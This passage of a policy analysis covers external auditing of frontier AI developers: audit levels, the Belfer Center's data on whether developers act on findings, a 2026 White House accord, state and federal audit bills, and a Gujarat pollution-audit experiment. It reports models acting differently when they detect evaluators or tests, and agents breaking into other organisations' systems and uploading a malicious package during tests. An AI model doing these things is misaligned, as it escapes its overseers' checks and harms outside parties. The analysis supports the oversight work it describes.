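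The levels mainly measure how hard it would be for the developer to fool the auditor. A model could also mislead both of them, and more access solves only part of that separate problem. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for AI developers. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had identified the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this. An AAL-4 audit could therefore prove that a developer was completely honest but still reach the wrong conclusions about its model.

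### Why a bank's audit depends on the developer's

Brundage and colleagues don't fully trust an audit of a deployer unless the underlying model is audited too. Suppose an auditor tests the bank's mortgage chatbot in March and finds that it behaves well. If the developer updates the model in April, the March results may no longer hold, even though the bank's own software hasn't changed, and neither the bank nor its auditor can see what the developer did.

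An audit of the model can't replace checks on the deployers, though, because deployers can combine safe components in unsafe ways. For example, a bank might connect a safe model to its payment system without setting a spending limit.

AIUC-1 could connect the two kinds of audit by requiring an outside report on weapons and cyberattack risks at AAL-1 or above, instead of accepting the developer's own results. Developers would then have a commercial reason to pay for such a report.

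Brundage and colleagues do not propose audits of catastrophic risk alone. Their four risk categories mix very large harms with everyday ones:

- **Intentional misuse** includes biological weapons and ordinary fraud.
- **Unintended behaviour** includes loss of control and the accidental deletion of important files.
- **Information security** includes theft of a model and leaks of users' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena** include emotional dependence on chatbots and help with self-harm.

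This is also a bundle, but it calls for auditors to state which risks they covered, what they left out and how confident they are. A developer could still get a thorough audit of its data protection and a quick one on loss of control, then advertise both as "audited". Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger that auditors will examine whatever is easiest to see instead of what matters most. To keep audits from becoming a checkbox exercise, they want auditors to choose their own methods and want a separate body to inspect the auditors' work.

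Several people who wrote the proposal would benefit from a larger audit market. Rajiv Dattani and Cristian Trout work for AIUC, and others work for METR and Apollo. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that Dattani also sits on METR's board. These interests are a reason for more caution about the proposal's estimates of cost and timing than about its argument about deployers, which doesn't depend on who makes it.

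### Do developers act on the findings?

The best evidence on this is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). It collected evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, picked out the findings that suggested a serious hazard, and searched for public evidence that the company had responded.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
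| Reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 | 449 |
| Separate findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

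A finding counted as having a company response only if the company documented a specific step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and said that the finding had prompted it. Only 25 of the 179 findings met this standard. Governments did little better. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures measure what companies reported, so they probably understate what companies did. A developer might fix a flaw quietly because announcing it would help attackers or embarrass the company. If developers had privately fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Brundage and colleagues, including the Belfer researcher Stephen Casper, report that developers did deal with problems that the British and American institutes found before release.

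The study's headline figures don't separate specialist evaluators from academics, and it makes no comparison with bundled certificates, so it can't show whether specialists have more or less influence than an AIUC-1 assessor. It does show that a good test is not enough, because outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone acted on the results. Local Law 144 had the same problem, since it required employers to publish their bias audits but not to fix any bias they found.

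The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal duties to respond to findings and verify repairs, similar to those in food safety and finance. Evaluators such as METR or Apollo could start without a new law by requiring developers, as a condition of each partnership, to answer every serious finding by a set date. The evaluator could then publish a table showing which problems it had retested, which the company disputed and which the company had not answered.

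Some critics object to the whole approach. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that it puts the burden of proof on the public, because developers may carry on until someone else shows that a system is dangerous. It also quotes the British institute's admission that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. On this view, testing sold on its own could distract from stricter rules, as a privacy certificate might. The objection is weaker where the law puts the duty on the developer. The EU code, for example, requires a developer to judge the risk acceptable before it goes ahead.

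### Could compliance revenue pay for the harder tests?

Working alone has helped METR protect its independence, but it has also kept the work small. AAL-2 audits of 15 developers at $1 million each would cost only $15 million, about 3% of what Gartner expected organisations to spend on AI governance in 2026. A small levy on that spending, or on developers, could pay for these audits without letting any developer choose its auditor.

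Revenue from ordinary companies could make evaluators more independent. In other fields, auditors usually treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their impartiality. An evaluator with six equal customers, all frontier developers, would get about 17% of its income from each. If it doubled its income by also working for banks and hospitals, each developer's share would fall to about 8%, and losing one would hurt it much less.

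It matters who buys the extra services. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators working inside a developer should have no other significant commercial business with it. An evaluator could meet this condition while selling security software to hospitals, but not if it sold a lot of the same software to the developer it was assessing. Financial auditing has had this problem too. Before Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen stood to lose about twice as much by upsetting Enron as it would have if it had only done the audit.

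Staffing problems are harder to solve with money. An evaluator that starts selling products needs engineers and salespeople, and its researchers may spend more time on customers' requests. Apollo has tried to limit this by separating its product staff from its evaluators, and says it is expanding both teams. It also expects product and evaluation work to help each other. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026), its monitoring team uses feedback from real deployments to improve its methods, and publishes what it learns so that frontier developers can improve their own monitoring.

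Apollo is therefore the closest there is to a test of whether compliance and security budgets can support alignment work. It could show the result by publishing each year how many people work on evaluations, how many work on Watcher, and how much of Watcher's revenue pays for research. If the evaluation team grows along with sales, Watcher is paying for the harder work. If sales grow while Apollo tests fewer frontier models or spends less time on each, Watcher is probably replacing that work.

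## The 2026 White House accord: who audits the frontier developers

Specialist evaluators had little competition for testing frontier models until 2026. That summer, models under test broke into real organisations' systems, and by December six companies had promised the White House to hire outside auditors. Compliance firms now want this work too, and nobody has settled who is qualified to do it.

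### From the summer's break-ins to the December deadlines

By early August, OpenAI was explaining how its autonomous agents had coordinated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. In mid-September, OpenAI identified six more incidents of its own, as Curi reported.

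Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

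The two failures in these cases call for different kinds of auditor. An ordinary security auditor could have found the open internet connection, but predicting how the models would behave once they were online requires people who study alignment.

The White House first responded with a meeting on 4 August, which *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described as an effort to end confusion about frontier model regulation. A voluntary framework followed. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

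The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In October the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, started work with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It met the companies on 3 December, and the White House then published the first dates. The December list includes SpaceX in place of xAI.

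| Deadline | What the six companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a review by an independent board committee |

The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline. A board committee will probably hold its January review without any audit findings, since an audit at even the lightest AI Assurance Level takes weeks to a few months.

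The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, does not name an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI had both made agreements with outside evaluators by November, so each already has candidates. Either company could meet the deadline without any new testing by calling one of these arrangements its external audit. That would be reasonable if the existing work is good, though the deadline would then have had no effect.

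### What the accord asks an auditor to check

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the accord's four layers. Each company should have:

- **Internal controls** that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
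- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and makes sure staff fix any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

Unlike AIUC-1, the accord covers alignment by name. It also leaves out privacy and bias, so it does not bundle alignment with them. But the auditor checks the company's controls, much as an accountant does in a SOC 2 audit, and a control can operate as intended without achieving much.

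Suppose a developer requires staff to review every alert from its monitoring software within an hour. An auditor samples 50 alerts, finds that staff reviewed all of them in time, and reports that this control works. But the software might be missing nine out of ten dangerous actions. To find out, someone has to trigger dangerous actions on purpose and count how many produce an alert. The accord's reference to "detection" gives a demanding auditor grounds for such a test, but a less demanding one could stop after checking the 50 alerts.

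The December statement says the companies are to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", which is broader than checking controls, and it drops the words "or evaluator". These differences may only be a press office's shorthand. Still, developers can cite one text to justify hiring an accountancy-style firm and the other to justify hiring a laboratory of alignment researchers.

The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes a duty to publish. Customers and regulators may therefore learn only that an audit took place.

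### Compliance firms and specialist evaluators want the same job

Curi described a race to become the trusted evaluator of frontier AI. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies, which gave other firms an opening. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many current evaluations focus on performance and neglect issues such as how often a model writes insecure code. Elon Musk made a more unusual proposal, that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models.

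Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord has a large gap because it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how an assessor should handle a conflict of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

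Desai gives the example of a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the firm also helped design the controls, it was checking its own work. Customers may also read the report as approval of the whole system, even if the main risks were outside the scope. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate.

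Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and rules along these lines would favour firms that already hold accreditations. The gap is still real, because a developer choosing its auditor this month has no agreed definition to follow. Desai's faith in the assurance profession is less convincing. The profession had had standards for competence and independence for decades when the allegations about Delve's SOC 2 reports appeared, and it responded by telling its reviewers to look more closely. Desai also cites the new AICPA and AIUC offering as progress, but it covers AI agents, not the frontier models behind them.

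Desai concedes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them. Assurance professionals, in Desai's view, know how to examine governance and evidence, but neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The summer's incidents support this view. On a joint team, one person could check the network settings while another tests whether the model stops when it notices that a target is real.

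### Personal ties and METR's reply

METR's critics object more to its staff's relationships than to its income. METR had investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, and Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

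METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. That timing answers the most serious version of the charge, that an investigator was examining OpenAI while their spouse sat on the board of its parent foundation. It doesn't settle how METR should handle its next investigation of OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of the developers are well suited to evaluating their models.

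An auditor's fees are easier to regulate than its staff's personal ties to developers. A rule can limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, and anyone with the accounts can check it. A rule against employing anyone with friends or relatives at a developer would exclude many of the few hundred people who do this work. A better rule would restrict which audits each person can work on. METR could keep the investigator in question off any audit of OpenAI, say so in its report, and assign that person to Google or Meta.

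Compliance firms have fewer personal ties to AI researchers but more commercial ties to developers. A consultancy may advise a developer on its controls, resell the developer's models to clients and hope to renew its audit contract next year. Neither kind of tie disqualifies an auditor under the accord.

### Three state laws and a federal draft

State legislators had begun writing audit rules before the incidents. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes measures that Illinois, California and Virginia enacted in 2026. The Coalition, an advocacy group, advised on the Illinois wording and testified for the California bills.

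Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for auditor access, record keeping and publishing results. California concentrated on the auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for them, and AB 1405 creates a public registry and bans anyone not on it from selling or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

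The most detailed proposal is the federal *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026. It would create licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold.

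| Rule | Who may audit | What they audit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | Whether the company's controls work | Presumably the developer |
| Illinois | An independent third party | The developer's safety practices and compliance | Presumably the developer |
| California | Auditors on the state registry | To follow standards not yet written | Presumably the audited company |
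| Virginia | To be decided | To be decided | To be decided |
| Draft federal Act | Organisations with a federal licence | Compliance, and whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough | The developer hires the auditor and presumably pays |

The draft answers most of Desai's questions. An applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. It would also have to submit its test methods for approval to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to its systems and staff on request, and the auditor would have to report any limits on its access. METR might find the independence test difficult because of its staff's friendships, and a large consultancy might find it difficult because of its AI clients.

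Besides checking paperwork, the auditor must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the draft defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. In a hypothetical example, a model has expected benefits of $50 billion. If the auditor puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. No current test can distinguish a 1% chance of such an event from a 10% chance, so the result would depend heavily on the judgement of an auditor the developer had chosen.

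After an audit, the developer would have 30 days to tell the government what it had done or planned to do about the findings, and the auditor would have to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. The Belfer Center researchers recommended a similar duty to respond. A developer that broke the audit rules could pay up to $1 million a day. But the audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

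The draft protects a licensed auditor from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had audited, except where victims can prove that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, a firm of 20 people might refuse the work because it could not insure itself against a $100 billion claim. But if liability doesn't keep auditors honest, the government would have to rely on checking their work and threatening to withdraw their licences.

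The draft would also block states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but they could still regulate deployment and use. Illinois's audit law might lose some of its force, and courts would have to decide how much. The federal audit rules would expire three years after the Act passed unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have a year to hire their first auditor, and audits would follow every six months, so there might be only about four rounds before the rules lapsed. In September, Curi reported a general view that Congress was unlikely to act soon.

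### The opposite worry, about everyone else

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside audits could neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an audit rule too narrow to change much. People who defend alignment work usually have the opposite concern, that privacy and bias checks will displace it.

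The federal draft shows why the group might worry. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few specified ways. The definition would not cover a model that helped employers reject a million qualified applicants. The accord's examples are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access. A developer could pass an audit under either document and then advertise that independent experts had found its AI safe.

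Separate audits don't have to cause this problem. Many everyday harms depend on how a bank or employer uses a model, and the federal draft leaves states free to regulate such uses. The greater risk is confusion about what an audit covered, which a plain statement of its scope would reduce. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, a difficulty that affects both kinds of audit.

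### Gujarat: what changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The debate over the accord has produced no evidence on whether it matters who picks and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from a pollution control experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

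Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a different arrangement for two years. The other 240 carried on as before.

At the selected factories, the researchers changed four things:

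- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the auditor's measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they had chosen convenient numbers instead of measuring. Auditors in the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest people.

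The factories then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The worst polluters made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator kept its severe penalties for extreme violations and honest reports now exposed those violations.

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of certified and uncertified companies, because the experiment assigned factories to the new arrangement at random. But it is a limited guide to AI. The experiment changed several things at once, so it could not show exactly how much each contributed. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable reading, but a frontier model may behave differently when it detects a test. And honest reports helped in Gujarat because a regulator could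 punish the factories, while the accord has no penalties.

### Which of these features current rules contain

Neither the accord nor the state laws, as the Transparency Coalition describes them, appear to include any of the four changes. The federal draft comes closest on back-checks.

| Change in Gujarat | Closest provision in the federal draft |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None, because the developer chooses among licensed auditors |
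| Fixed fee from a central fund | None for the audit itself, although developers and auditors could pay fees towards the cost of federal oversight |
| Random back-checks | The director may order another audit to "reproduce or validate" findings, but doesn't have to, and the developer hires the auditor for that one too |
| Pay for accuracy | None, although an inaccurate auditor could lose its licence |

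When New York State auditors repeated New York City's review of bias audits, they found many potential problems that the city had missed. Back-checks of AI audits might find similar oversights.

A small levy on frontier developers could pay for a version of the Gujarat system. For each company, a public body would exclude auditors with a conflict of interest and choose one of the rest at random. Random selection would do little good until there were more qualified auditors, because with only two or three candidates, a developer could guess who might be chosen and stay on good terms with all of them.

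Back-checks would be more practical at first. Suppose an auditor reports 200 test results and invented 20 of them. If a second team reruns 20 of the 200 at random, it has about an 89% chance of picking at least one invented result. The developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the model for the second team. Since models don't always give the same answer twice, the team would need to repeat each test several times. Reruns wouldn't reveal that a test was too easy, so the second team should also write some tests of its own.

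The director could order random reruns under the current draft. Assigning auditors randomly and paying them centrally would mean changing the text, which now requires each developer to retain its own auditor.
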